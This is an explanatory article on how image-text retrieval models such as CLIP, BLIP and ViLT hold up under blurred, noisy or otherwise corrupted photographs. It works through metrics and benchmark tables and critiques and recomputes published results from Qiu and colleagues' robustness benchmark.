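# Image-text retrieval under image corruption

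## How image-text retrieval works and how its robustness is measured

Image-text retrieval means searching a collection for the captions that describe a given picture, or for the pictures that match a given text. Photo search on phones, product search from a snapshot and the lookup step of some AI assistants depend on it. Researchers mostly test it on clean photographs, but the pictures that people submit or store are often blurred, noisy, badly cropped or heavily compressed. Such damage is usually called image corruption if nobody designed it to fool the system. In experiments, a program applies the corruption at a set strength, called the severity. A search can fail under corruption because of the model, but also because of what else the collection contains, which makes robustness harder to measure in retrieval than in classification.

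### The search, step by step

A search starts with a query, which is a picture, a text or both together. The gallery is the set of items to search, for example 5,000 captions. Before any query arrives, a model converts every gallery item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the system stores these lists. When a query comes in, the model embeds it as well, and the system compares the new embedding with each stored one. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

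cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the model first scales every embedding to length 1, the denominator of the cosine similarity is 1, so the system needs only one dot product per gallery item. For example, with two-number embeddings, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 to a caption at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 to a caption at (1, 0). The system sorts the gallery by these scores and returns the first K items.

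### Three kinds of model

Many robustness studies start from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is a dual encoder, in which one network embeds images, another embeds texts, and the two interact only through the dot product of their embeddings. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of all other combinations. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), replaces this batch-wide comparison with a separate yes-or-no decision on whether each pair matches. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives SigLIP's pair score as e^s · (i · t) + b, where i and t are the two embeddings and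 the scale e^s and offset b are the same for all pairs. Because the scale is positive and both values are shared, they don't change the order of the search results, so SigLIP ranks by the dot product, as CLIP does.

Other models score a picture and a text jointly. ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) joins the words of a caption and the patches of a picture into one sequence and runs a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, over all of it. A small output layer, the matching head, then estimates whether the caption and picture belong together. Kim and colleagues wanted this closer interaction because a classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings reached only 50.99% accuracy at judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures, where guessing gives 50%. That is a reasoning task, though, and CLIP retrieves captions very well. With joint scoring, nothing can be computed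 in advance. The usual test set of Flickr30K, a collection of everyday photographs, has 1,000 pictures with five captions each, so scoring every pair takes 5 million runs of the transformer, whereas a dual encoder needs 6,000 encodings and some multiplication.

BLIP, a Salesforce model introduced by Li, Li and colleagues in *BLIP* (2022), combines the two approaches. Its embeddings first pick the k most similar candidates, with k set to 128 on Flickr30K and 256 on COCO, a larger photograph collection. Its matching head then scores only those candidates. For the successor model BLIP-2, *ELIP* (2025) describes a final ranking that adds the head's score to the embedding similarity. The shortlist is a weak point under corruption because the head can reorder the candidates in it but cannot recover a correct caption that blur has pushed to rank 129 on Flickr30K.

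The two matching heads were also trained differently. ViLT's training replaces the correct image with a random wrong one half the time. BLIP's training samples mismatched pairs with high embedding similarity more often, which gives it more hard negatives, wrong items that closely resemble the right one. One would expect BLIP's approach to help when a corrupted image leaves several close candidates, though neither paper tests this.

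VLM-based embedding models are the newest kind. Developers build them from multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, and have them output an embedding instead of an answer. The network encodes a picture and a question together as one list of numbers, which the system can store and compare as efficiently as CLIP's. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of searches from phone photographs, includes twelve such models, among them Qwen3-VL-Embedding and GME. A dual encoder cannot directly embed a query that combines a picture and text, so Chen and colleagues average its picture-to-picture and text-to-text similarities with equal weights.

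### Recall, RSUM and relative drop

The standard score is recall at K:

R@K = (queries with a correct item among the first K results) / (all queries)

If a correct caption ranks first for 120 of 200 image queries, in the top five for 170 and in the top ten for 184, then R@1 is 60%, R@5 is 85% and R@10 is 92%. One correct caption is enough even when an image has five, which is one reason why finding captions for images usually scores higher than finding images for captions.

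RSUM is the sum of six such numbers, R@1, R@5 and R@10 for each search direction, so its maximum is 600. If the text-to-picture direction scores 45, 75 and 85 in the same invented test, RSUM is 60 + 85 + 92 + 45 + 75 + 85 = 442.

To express what corruption costs, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, use the relative drop, which they name the MultiModal Impact score (MMI):

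relative drop = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

Suppose blur lowers the six numbers to 42, 78, 88, 33, 66 and 79. RSUM is then 386, and its relative drop is 56 / 442, or 12.7%. For the same model and pictures, the relative drop in R@1 for picture queries is 18 / 60, or 30%. R@5 and R@10 make up most of RSUM and change little because they are near their maximum. The relative drop in RSUM therefore looks mild, and it is a mistake to compare it with a relative drop in R@1 from another study.

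The measure also separates robustness from quality. A model whose score falls from 80 to 60 loses 25%, while one that falls from 50 to 40 loses 20%. The second is more robust by Qiu and colleagues' definition, but the first still scores higher on corrupted pictures. Someone choosing a search engine would want to know both the percentage lost and the score itself.

### Corruption suites and severity

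Most of the corruptions in these studies descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built to test image classifiers. It applies 15 corruption types from four families to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate low light, the graininess of light itself and bit errors
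- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom, the last as when a camera moves rapidly towards an object
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, for a total of 75 settings. Qiu and colleagues added speckle noise and a stylising filter that breaks up shape and texture, bringing the total to 17 types and 85 settings. *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* (2025) applies 16 types to images. SnapBench has 15 of its own, such as watermarks and interface overlays, at three severities.

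Severity levels are settings in the program that corrupts the images, and they have no common unit. Level 3 is the middle level in one benchmark suite and the highest in another, and at the same level fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for this by dividing a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. They also computed a version that first subtracts each network's errors on clean images. ResNet-50, a later network, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but most of that lead came from its better clean accuracy. By the second measure, it was if anything less robust than AlexNet. Papers also differ in which severities they report. Qiu and colleagues average over severities, while *Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* (2024) compares methods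 on COCO images at maximum severity, where scores will look much worse.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one picture, chosen by an attacker to make a particular model fail. Corruption programs have no access to the model, and the damage they do is often easy to see. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average, E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y), where P is the chance that classifier f still gives the right label y to picture x after a corruption c from a set C. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y), where the attacker may pick any change δ smaller than a budget b. Good results on a corruption suite are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

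### A blurred query, with invented scores

One example has a photograph of a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee and a gallery of six captions, only the first of which is correct.

| Caption | Score, clean photograph | Score, blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee (correct) | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| A brown dog leaps for a red ball | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| A dog runs across a lawn | 0.26 | 0.24 |
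| Two children play in a park | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A man rides a horse on a beach | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A plate of pasta on a table | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Blur makes the frisbee hard to distinguish from the grass. The correct caption mentions the frisbee, so its similarity score falls by 0.08, while the score of the lawn caption, which doesn't mention it, falls by 0.02. The correct caption drops from first to third, so the query no longer counts as a hit for R@1 but still counts for R@5.

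The correct caption lost first place because its score fell by 0.08 while the wrong caption's fell by only 0.04. Had every caption lost 0.08, the order would have stayed the same. In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the margin as the score of the best correct item minus the score of the best wrong one. Here it goes from 0.31 − 0.29 = +0.02 to 0.23 − 0.25 = −0.02, and R@1 succeeds only while it is positive. These scores are invented, but Mao and colleagues measured the same pattern in CLIP. When they masked parts of the query picture or deleted words from the query text, similarity to the correct match fell by more than similarity to the hardest negative. They also trained simple classifiers to read the broad category of a scene or object from CLIP's embeddings. Among queries that had been readable and correctly matched, 22% to 31% kept a readable category after the damage but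 lost first place, as if the embedding still contained the dog but not the frisbee. Their evidence concerns masking, and blur may behave somewhat differently.

*Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* describes a related effect, in which corrupted queries bunch together in the embedding space. Queries with nearly the same embedding return nearly the same list, which cannot be right for all of them.

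Removing the two other dog captions from the gallery puts the correct caption back in first place for the blurred photograph, at 0.23 against 0.19, with the same model and the same blur. How much corruption a search can tolerate therefore depends on its hard negatives, the wrong captions that closely resemble the correct one. Gallery size has a similar influence, because every extra item is another that could outscore the correct one. Suppose each wrong caption independently has a probability p of outscoring the correct one, where p is 1 in 10,000 for a clean query and 5 in 10,000 for a blurred one. With M wrong captions, the correct one stays first with probability (1 − p)^M.

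| Wrong captions in the gallery | R@1, clean | R@1, blurred | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 8.2% | 86.5% |

Real captions are not independent, but results from Mao and colleagues point the same way. As a mask over the centre of the query picture grew from 25% to 75%, the R@1 of unmodified CLIP fell by 68% on Flickr30K (from 54.1% to 17.5%), which has 1,000 test pictures, and by 84% on COCO (from 27.7% to 4.4%), which has 5,000. This is only suggestive, because the two collections differ in more than size.

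### Corrupting the gallery instead

Turn the search round. The query is now the frisbee sentence and the gallery holds six pictures, again with invented scores.

| Picture | All clean | All blurred | Only the correct one blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with frisbee (correct) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dog with ball | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Children in a park | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
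| Rider on a beach | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Plate of pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The correct picture scores 0.24 in both corrupted cases. When all six pictures are blurred, the other scores fall too, and the correct picture still ranks first, with half the margin. When only the correct picture is blurred, it ranks third, behind two sharp pictures. Blurring every picture does less harm than blurring only the target, but it can still change the ranking, because a slightly larger drop in the correct picture's score would have moved it out of first place. In an archive that mixes good and bad cameras, the bad pictures are closer to the case in the last column.

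Studies differ in whether they corrupt the query or the gallery, which affects how to read their results. Mao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues corrupt only the query. *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (2025) uses text queries to search a gallery of corrupted ImageNet images. In Flickr30K-IP and COCO-IP, the corrupted test sets of Qiu and colleagues, a corrupted image is the query in image-to-text search and part of the gallery in text-to-image search, and RSUM adds the scores from both directions.

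Whichever side is corrupted, the clean and corrupted runs must share the same targets and, apart from the corruption itself, the same gallery. Otherwise, as the gallery-size table shows, a clean run against 1,000 wrong captions scores 90.5% and a blurred run against 100 scores 95.1%, which would wrongly suggest that blur improves retrieval. Chen and colleagues build SnapBench around this pairing, so each corrupted query keeps the gallery and correct answers of its clean version. They compute the gallery embeddings once per model and reuse them, so each new corruption requires encoding only the queries. ImageNet-C tests classifiers and so has no gallery, but it is also paired, because Hendrycks and Dietterich apply all 75 corruption settings to the same validation images with the same labels. Chen and colleagues are wrong to say that it lacks pairing because it uses new test instances for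 each corruption.

The benchmark keeps the same correct answers at high severity, although severe image corruption can remove the evidence for them. For texts, Qiu and colleagues check that a perturbed sentence still means roughly what the original meant, retry up to 100 times if it does not, and discard it if every attempt fails. The severity settings for images include no such check. If a crop cuts the frisbee out of a photograph, the benchmark still counts the frisbee caption as correct and the ball caption as wrong, even though the remaining pixels do not show which is right.

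## CLIP and BLIP on corrupted Flickr30K and COCO photographs

Qiu and colleagues posted their benchmark in December 2022 and published a longer version in a journal in 2024. At the time, they knew of no other benchmark that measured how corrupted data affects models combining images and text. The models are now old, but the benchmark is still a useful starting point because it tests CLIP, BLIP and three of their contemporaries on the same corruptions. Its tables contradict some of its conclusions.

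### The test sets and the models

Qiu and colleagues made Flickr30K-IP and COCO-IP (IP stands for image perturbation) by applying all 85 corruption settings to the usual test photographs, 1,000 from Flickr30K and 5,000 from COCO, and leaving the captions unchanged. Each photograph has five captions, so the caption galleries hold 5,000 and 25,000 items. The paper's retrieval results are averaged over the five severities for each corruption type, so the tables don't show whether a model's performance declines gradually or collapses at level 5.

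Besides CLIP, BLIP and ViLT, the comparison includes ALBEF and TCL. Like BLIP, both compare embeddings first and then rescore a shortlist with a joint network. TCL adds to ALBEF a training objective that compares pictures with pictures and texts with texts. CLIP and TCL each appear in a zero-shot version, with no further training for the test collection, and a fine-tuned version, with extra training on matching photographs and captions. The other three appear only in fine-tuned form, making seven entries.

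Qiu and colleagues took the benchmark's clean scores from each model's original paper instead of running the clean photographs themselves, so the clean and corrupted runs may differ in more than the corruption. Their tests with altered captions and unaltered pictures give a way to check this. Very mild caption changes, such as a stray punctuation mark, should barely affect the score, and for most entries the best of these runs comes within 2 RSUM points of the published clean score. On Flickr30K, however, the gap is at least 15 points for zero-shot TCL and 12 for ViLT. If the mild runs are the better baseline, TCL's loss from corrupted pictures is 22.1% instead of the published 24.2%, and ViLT's is 19.9% instead of 21.7%. Neither correction changes the order of the models.

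Corrupted pictures might also stop matching their captions, and a failed search could then result from a flaw in the test. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues had ten volunteers each judge whether picture and text still belonged together in 5,000 pairs. The pairs were drawn at random from the COCO data and had either a corrupted picture or an altered caption. The volunteers accepted 99.00% of the pairs on average, with individual rates from 98.50% to 99.42%.

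This result is good evidence for the benchmark as a whole but weaker evidence for its hardest cases. If half of the pairs had a corrupted picture and every corruption type was equally common, zoom-blurred pictures made up about 3% of the sample, so the volunteers could have rejected a third of them and still reached 99% overall. Their task was also easier than retrieval. A person shown a blurred photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog will probably accept the pair, but a model searching COCO has to rank one of five correct captions above 24,995 wrong ones.

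### Clean and corrupted RSUM

The scores in the table are RSUM, which has a maximum of 600. Qiu and colleagues published the scores for corrupted photographs as averages over the 17 corruption types.

| Model | Flickr30K clean | Flickr30K corrupted | Relative drop | COCO clean | COCO corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 522.0 | 408.7 | 21.7% | 441.5 | 356.5 | 19.3% |
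| CLIP, zero-shot | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5% | 394.5 | 350.3 | 11.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 544.3 | 499.3 | 8.3% | 420.5 | 358.5 | 14.7% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 563.8 | 427.4 | 24.2% | 477.2 | 371.8 | 22.1% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 573.4 | 516.2 | 10.0% | 497.2 | 430.9 | 13.3% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 577.7 | 527.3 | 8.7% | 504.6 | 438.3 | 13.1% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 580.9 | 527.2 | 9.2% | 516.6 | 458.7 | 11.2% |

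All seven models score lower on corrupted images, and five of them lose a larger share of their score on COCO, where the gallery is five times as large. Zero-shot CLIP has the smallest relative drop on Flickr30K, but its average score on corrupted images is 28 points below those of BLIP and ALBEF, which are about equal and the highest on that dataset. On COCO, BLIP has the highest average score on corrupted images, over 100 points above zero-shot CLIP.

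BLIP's published corrupted average on COCO, 458.7, appears to be an arithmetic error. The 17 published scores average 457.3, which makes the relative drop 11.5%. BLIP is then no longer tied with zero-shot CLIP, but the 0.3-point difference is too small to rank the two models.

According to the journal abstract, the models are more sensitive to image perturbations than to text perturbations such as typing errors and rewordings. This is true of BLIP on Flickr30K, which loses 9.2% when the images are perturbed and 3.9% when the captions are. Zero-shot CLIP is instead more sensitive to text perturbations, losing 6.5% with perturbed images and 7.8% with perturbed captions.

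### The corruptions ranked by harm

Adding up RSUM over all seven entries shows what share each corruption type costs.

| Corruption | RSUM lost, Flickr30K | RSUM lost, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 32.6% | 44.9% |
| Pixelation | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| Stylisation | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| Snow | 18.2% | 25.2% |
| Motion blur | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Defocus blur | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Impulse noise | 12.6% | 13.1% |
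| Gaussian noise | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Shot noise | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Frost | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| Elastic stretching | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Contrast | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Fog | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Speckle noise | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| JPEG compression | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Glass blur | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Brightness | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Zoom blur and pixelation hurt retrieval most, and glass blur and brightness hurt it least. Qiu and colleagues say that zoom blur "consistently" has the highest impact, which is a little too strong, because it is the worst corruption in only nine of the 14 combinations of model and collection. On Flickr30K, stylisation hurts both versions of CLIP more than zoom blur does, and pixelation hurts both versions of TCL more. On COCO, snow hurts fine-tuned CLIP more, by less than 2 points.

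Zoom blur lowers RSUM ten times as much as glass blur. To check whether some corruptions simply degrade the pictures more, Qiu and colleagues used two standard measures. SSIM is 1 for an identical picture and falls as local structure changes, while LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look, is 0 for an identical one. At severity 5, zoom blur scores 0.36 on SSIM and 0.69 on LPIPS, and glass blur scores 0.32 and 0.70, so the two degrade pictures about equally by these measures. Gaussian noise degrades them more, scoring 0.19 and 0.99, yet it lowers RSUM at most a third as much as zoom blur does. Image quality scores would therefore be a poor way to predict which photographs a search engine will mishandle.

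A more likely reason is that zoom blur moves parts of the picture much farther than glass blur does. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture at growing magnifications, up to a factor of 1.33 at level 5, so a point 300 pixels from the centre smears over about 100 pixels. Glass blur only shuffles pixels among near neighbours. The models shrink a photograph before they process it, which probably hides much of the shuffling but little of the smearing. Qiu and colleagues don't test this idea, but another of their experiments fits it. They ran 14 ordinary image classifiers on corrupted ImageNet pictures, which are usually only 224 pixels wide. Glass blur was no longer mild there, with a mean accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 44.5% under zoom blur and 74.9% under changed brightness. A ranking of corruptions may therefore hold only for pictures of a similar size. Zoom blur was the worst corruption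 for only three of the 14 classifiers, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that it is also the worst for classifiers.

None of these corruptions lowers retrieval scores nearly as much as a deliberate attack. Qiu and colleagues also tested FGSM, which changes each pixel in one small step in the direction that increases the model's error. It reduced the RSUM of fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30K from 544.3 to 358.2, a drop of 34%, compared with 18% for zoom blur. ALBEF's RSUM fell 43% under FGSM, compared with an average of 8.7% under the corruptions.

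### Captions for a picture and pictures for a caption

RSUM combines caption retrieval, where the query is corrupted, with picture retrieval, where the whole gallery is corrupted. For corrupted pictures, the appendix of Qiu and colleagues reports the two directions separately but gives no clean recall for either. Recall under the mildest change in their caption experiment can stand in for clean recall, because that change leaves RSUM within 2 points of the clean score for every entry below. The corrupted figures are again averages over the 17 corruption types.

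| Model and collection | Captions for a picture: R@1, nearly clean → corrupted | Relative drop | Pictures for a caption: R@1, nearly clean → corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP zero-shot, Flickr30K | 86.4 → 75.3 | 12.9% | 66.0 → 60.8 | 7.9% |
| CLIP fine-tuned, Flickr30K | 85.0 → 73.7 | 13.3% | 73.5 → 63.8 | 13.2% |
| BLIP, Flickr30K | 97.3 → 83.0 | 14.7% | 87.2 → 73.0 | 16.2% |
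| CLIP zero-shot, COCO | 57.5 → 45.9 | 20.2% | 36.1 → 32.4 | 10.3% |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.8 → 66.9 | 18.3% | 63.9 → 53.8 | 15.8% |

R@1 mostly drops much more than RSUM. On Flickr30K, BLIP's RSUM drops 9.2%, and the model loses about 15% of its correct first results.

For zero-shot CLIP, corrupting the query lowers retrieval performance roughly twice as much as corrupting the gallery. That fits the idea that when every picture is blurred, the wrong pictures become less similar to the caption along with the right one. But the two drops are equal for fine-tuned CLIP, and for BLIP on Flickr30K a corrupted gallery does more harm. The two search directions also differ in other ways, since a picture has five correct captions while a caption has only one correct picture, and the caption gallery is five times as large as the picture gallery. Isolating the effect of the corrupted side would require corrupting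 the queries and the gallery separately within the same search direction.

Zero-shot CLIP and BLIP have almost the same relative drop in RSUM on COCO, but which one looks more robust depends on the retrieval direction. In image-to-text retrieval, BLIP loses 18.3% of its R@1 and CLIP loses 20.2%. In text-to-image retrieval, CLIP loses 10.3% and BLIP loses 15.8%.

Zoom blur has the most extreme effect. BLIP ranks a correct caption first for 81.8% of nearly clean COCO queries but for only 30.7% of zoom-blurred ones, a relative loss of 62%. Zero-shot CLIP starts 24 points lower but reaches 32.4% under the same blur, slightly ahead of BLIP. It also leads on zoom-blurred Flickr30K pictures, at 62.3% against 56.2%. BLIP keeps its lead on average across the 17 corruption types, but that average is of little help to someone whose users' photographs all have the same kind of corruption.

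### Why fine-tuning raises both the clean score and the drop

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's RSUM on clean COCO images by 26.0 points, from 394.5 to 420.5, and on corrupted images by 8.2 points, from 350.3 to 358.5. The relative drop under corruption grew from 11.2% to 14.7% because the clean score improved by 6.6% and the corrupted score by only 2.3%.

On Flickr30K, fine-tuning CLIP raises the clean score by 10.6 points but the corrupted average by only 0.1. The second figure is somewhat uncertain because the main table and the appendix give different scores for fine-tuned CLIP under snow (464.4 and 503.0, respectively) and frost (503.2 and 532.5). With the appendix values, the corrupted average would be 503.3 and the relative drop 7.5%, still larger than zero-shot CLIP's 6.5%.

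Harsher corruption leaves less of the gain from fine-tuning. On Flickr30K, the fine-tuned model leads the zero-shot model by 13.4 points under changed brightness and 10.0 in fog, but trails it by 10.7 under stylisation, 13.4 under zoom blur and 15.6 under pixelation. A plausible explanation is that further training on clean photographs teaches the model to tell similar pairs apart by fine details, which zoom blur and pixelation destroy. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for using coarser evidence when those details are missing. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Testing it would require fine-tuning on corrupted pictures.

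Fine-tuning also improved CLIP's retrieval in only one direction. On nearly clean Flickr30K data, it raised text-to-image R@1 from 66.0% to 73.5% but lowered image-to-text R@1 from 86.4% to 85.0%. On corrupted images, the fine-tuned model was 3 points better than the zero-shot model at finding images and 1.6 points worse at finding captions.

Fine-tuning can also improve robustness. It reduced TCL's relative drop from 24.2% to 10.0% on Flickr30K and from 22.1% to 13.3% on COCO. TCL gained 9.6 points on clean Flickr30K photographs and 88.8 on corrupted ones. Even if zero-shot TCL's doubtful clean score inflates its drop by 2 points, most of the improvement is real. Unlike zero-shot TCL, zero-shot CLIP was already fairly robust and so had robustness to lose.

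### Training data, captioning objective and alignment maps

Qiu and colleagues name zero-shot CLIP as the model most robust to corrupted pictures, and their table supports this, though only narrowly on COCO. A few sentences later they write that BLIP has the lowest relative drop on both collections, for image and text perturbations alike. The table does not support this for corrupted pictures, where BLIP ranks fourth of seven models on Flickr30K, behind ALBEF and both versions of CLIP, and roughly ties with zero-shot CLIP on COCO. BLIP does come first with altered captions, losing 3.9% on Flickr30K and 6.6% on COCO.

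The paper suggests that CLIP's robustness is possibly due to its 400 million training pairs, citing earlier work in which image classifiers trained on large and varied datasets were often more robust. The explanation is reasonable, but a comparison of five models that differ in nearly everything can't confirm it. CLIP also differs from the others in architecture and training objective. Fine-tuned CLIP was pretrained on the same 400 million pairs, yet on COCO it loses a larger share of its performance than fine-tuned ALBEF or TCL, so the size of the original training set can't be the only factor. A proper test would train one architecture on datasets of different sizes and evaluate each copy on the same corruptions.

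They propose a different cause for BLIP, which learns to write captions as well as to match them. They suspect that this generative objective makes its representations more robust. The shorter workshop paper by Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking Robustness Under Distribution Shift of Multimodal Image-Text Models*, covered six models and three tasks, and presented as an observation that models with generative objectives "tend to be more robust". The journal version no longer has the statement in its abstract and calls it a hypothesis in the text. The data support no more than a hypothesis, because BLIP is the only one of the five retrieval models with such an objective.

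ALBEF is BLIP's closest relative that doesn't write captions. ALBEF has the smaller drop on Flickr30K (8.7% against 9.2%), while BLIP has the smaller drop on COCO (at most 11.5% against 13.1%). The Flickr30K order depends entirely on snow and frost. Without them, BLIP's drop there is 8.3% and ALBEF's is 9.1%. Under snow, BLIP drops 21.4% on Flickr30K and ALBEF only 7.9%, whereas BLIP handles snow better than ALBEF on COCO. The published figures for fine-tuned CLIP also contradict each other for snow and frost on Flickr30K, and only there, so something may have gone wrong in those runs. BLIP may well be a little more robust than ALBEF, but that doesn't show that caption writing is the reason, because the two models also differ in their training data.

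Qiu and colleagues also recommend TCL's extra objective because TCL lost far less performance than ALBEF in their visual reasoning test. In retrieval, however, fine-tuned TCL loses slightly more than ALBEF on both Flickr30K and COCO.

The last piece of evidence is a set of maps showing where the model places each word of a caption in its photograph. A method called optimal transport makes each map by matching words to patches of the picture so that the total difference between their representations is as small as possible. On clean photographs, the maps put words on the right objects. They still look sensible under glass blur and changed brightness, but not under zoom blur or pixelation.

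The maps agree with the ranking of corruptions, but they are limited evidence. Qiu and colleagues show them for selected examples and for corruptions they already knew to be the best and worst cases, but don't measure how often the maps go wrong. A bad map could cause a failed match or be another symptom of a damaged representation. The maps also can't explain CLIP's results, because CLIP compares one embedding per image with one per caption and doesn't match individual words to patches.

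### What later studies kept and replaced

The corruption programs have stayed in use longer than the models. Both *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* and *Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* still test on pictures corrupted by a program.

Other benchmarks changed the design. Qiu's *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* expands the list of corruptions to 40 types but tests 34 low-level abilities of multimodal language models, so it doesn't update the retrieval scores. SnapBench still tests retrieval, but with different images and corruptions and mostly different models. It also pairs clean and corrupted runs, which removes the kind of doubt that exists about the clean scores of ViLT and TCL.

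## Retrieval and captioning compared on the same corrupted photographs

Finding a caption and writing one both require a model to recognise what a picture shows, and the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues tests both tasks on corrupted photographs. They ran five captioning models on COCO photographs with the same 17 corruption types and five severities as in their retrieval tests. BLIP is the only one of the five that they also tested on retrieval, using a separately fine-tuned copy. Once an arithmetic error in the published averages is corrected, whether corruption hurts BLIP's captioning more than its retrieval depends on which scores one compares. The uncorrected averages show a larger percentage drop in every caption score than in RSUM.

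### What the caption scores measure

A search either returns a correct caption in first place or fails to, whereas a written caption can be partly right. Automatic scores measure how much it overlaps with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Qiu and colleagues use the four kinds of score offered by the COCO evaluation server, which *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) introduced:

- BLEU-1 is the share of the model's words that also occur in a human caption. A repeated word counts only as often as the human caption contains it. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of this share for sequences of one, two, three and four words. BLEU also penalises captions that are too short.
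- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both captions contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. P is the length of that series divided by the length of the model's caption, and R is its length divided by that of the human caption. *Video Captioning* (2022) gives the score as (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P), where a larger β gives R more weight.
- METEOR matches single words and also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem.
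- CIDEr is a cosine similarity between the two captions, computed on sequences of up to four words. It gives little weight to words and phrases that occur in the captions of many pictures, because, as *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning* (2022) explains, they probably carry less information. It is not a percentage, and BLIP scores 133.3 on clean photographs.

Suppose the only human caption for the frisbee photograph is "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee", and a model writes one of two wrong captions.

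| Model's caption | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr, single words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brown dog leaps for a red ball | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 78% |
| A man rides a horse on a beach | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The first caption shares seven of its eight words with the human one. For BLEU-4, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 1/2, whose fourth root is 0.841. The CIDEr figure uses invented word counts for a collection of 5,000 photographs. The word "a" appears in the captions of all 5,000, "brown", "for" and "red" in 500 each, "dog" and "ball" in 250 each, "frisbee" in 50 and "leaps" in 25. Each word's weight is log(5,000/count), so leaving out "frisbee" lowers the score more than leaving out "red" would.

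The second caption is wrong about everything but scores 25% on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L because the word "a" matches. CIDEr gives "a" no weight, so the caption scores zero. If either caption ranked first in a search, R@1 would count the search as a complete failure.

### BLIP's losses, published and recomputed

| BLIP on COCO | Clean | Corrupted, published | Drop, published | Corrupted, recomputed | Drop, recomputed |
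|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, BLEU-1 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 10.7% |
| Captioning, ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 49.9 | 16.8% | 52.8 | 11.9% |
| Captioning, METEOR | 31.0 | 24.4 | 21.5% | 25.8 | 16.8% |
| Captioning, BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 26.4% | 30.9 | 22.0% |
| Captioning, CIDEr | 133.3 | 93.1 | 30.1% | 98.6 | 26.0% |
| Retrieval, RSUM | 516.6 | 458.7 | 11.2% | 457.3 | 11.5% |
| Retrieval, R@1, captions for a picture | 81.8 | not given | not given | 66.9 | 18.3% |
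| Retrieval, R@1, pictures for a caption | 63.9 | not given | not given | 53.8 | 15.8% |

The clean R@1 values are the nearly clean ones, from the run in which only stray punctuation altered the captions.

The published caption averages are too low. BLIP's 17 ROUGE-L scores add up to 898.4, so their mean is 52.8, but the published average is 49.9, which is the sum divided by 18. Dividing by 18 also reproduces, to within rounding, all 14 caption averages for BLIP and GRIT, another captioning model in the benchmark. A spreadsheet formula that counted one column too many would explain the error, which inflates each of BLIP's caption drops in the table by four to five percentage points.

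In the published numbers, captioning looks clearly more fragile than retrieval, since even the smallest caption drop, 15.7% on BLEU-1, is well above the 11.2% drop in RSUM. After recomputation, the drops in BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are within a percentage point of the drop in RSUM. Both R@1 drops are larger than those two, and the BLEU-4 and CIDEr drops are larger still. BLIP's captioning therefore looks more robust than its retrieval if ROUGE-L is compared with R@1, but less robust if CIDEr is compared with RSUM.

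### Why the answer depends on the score

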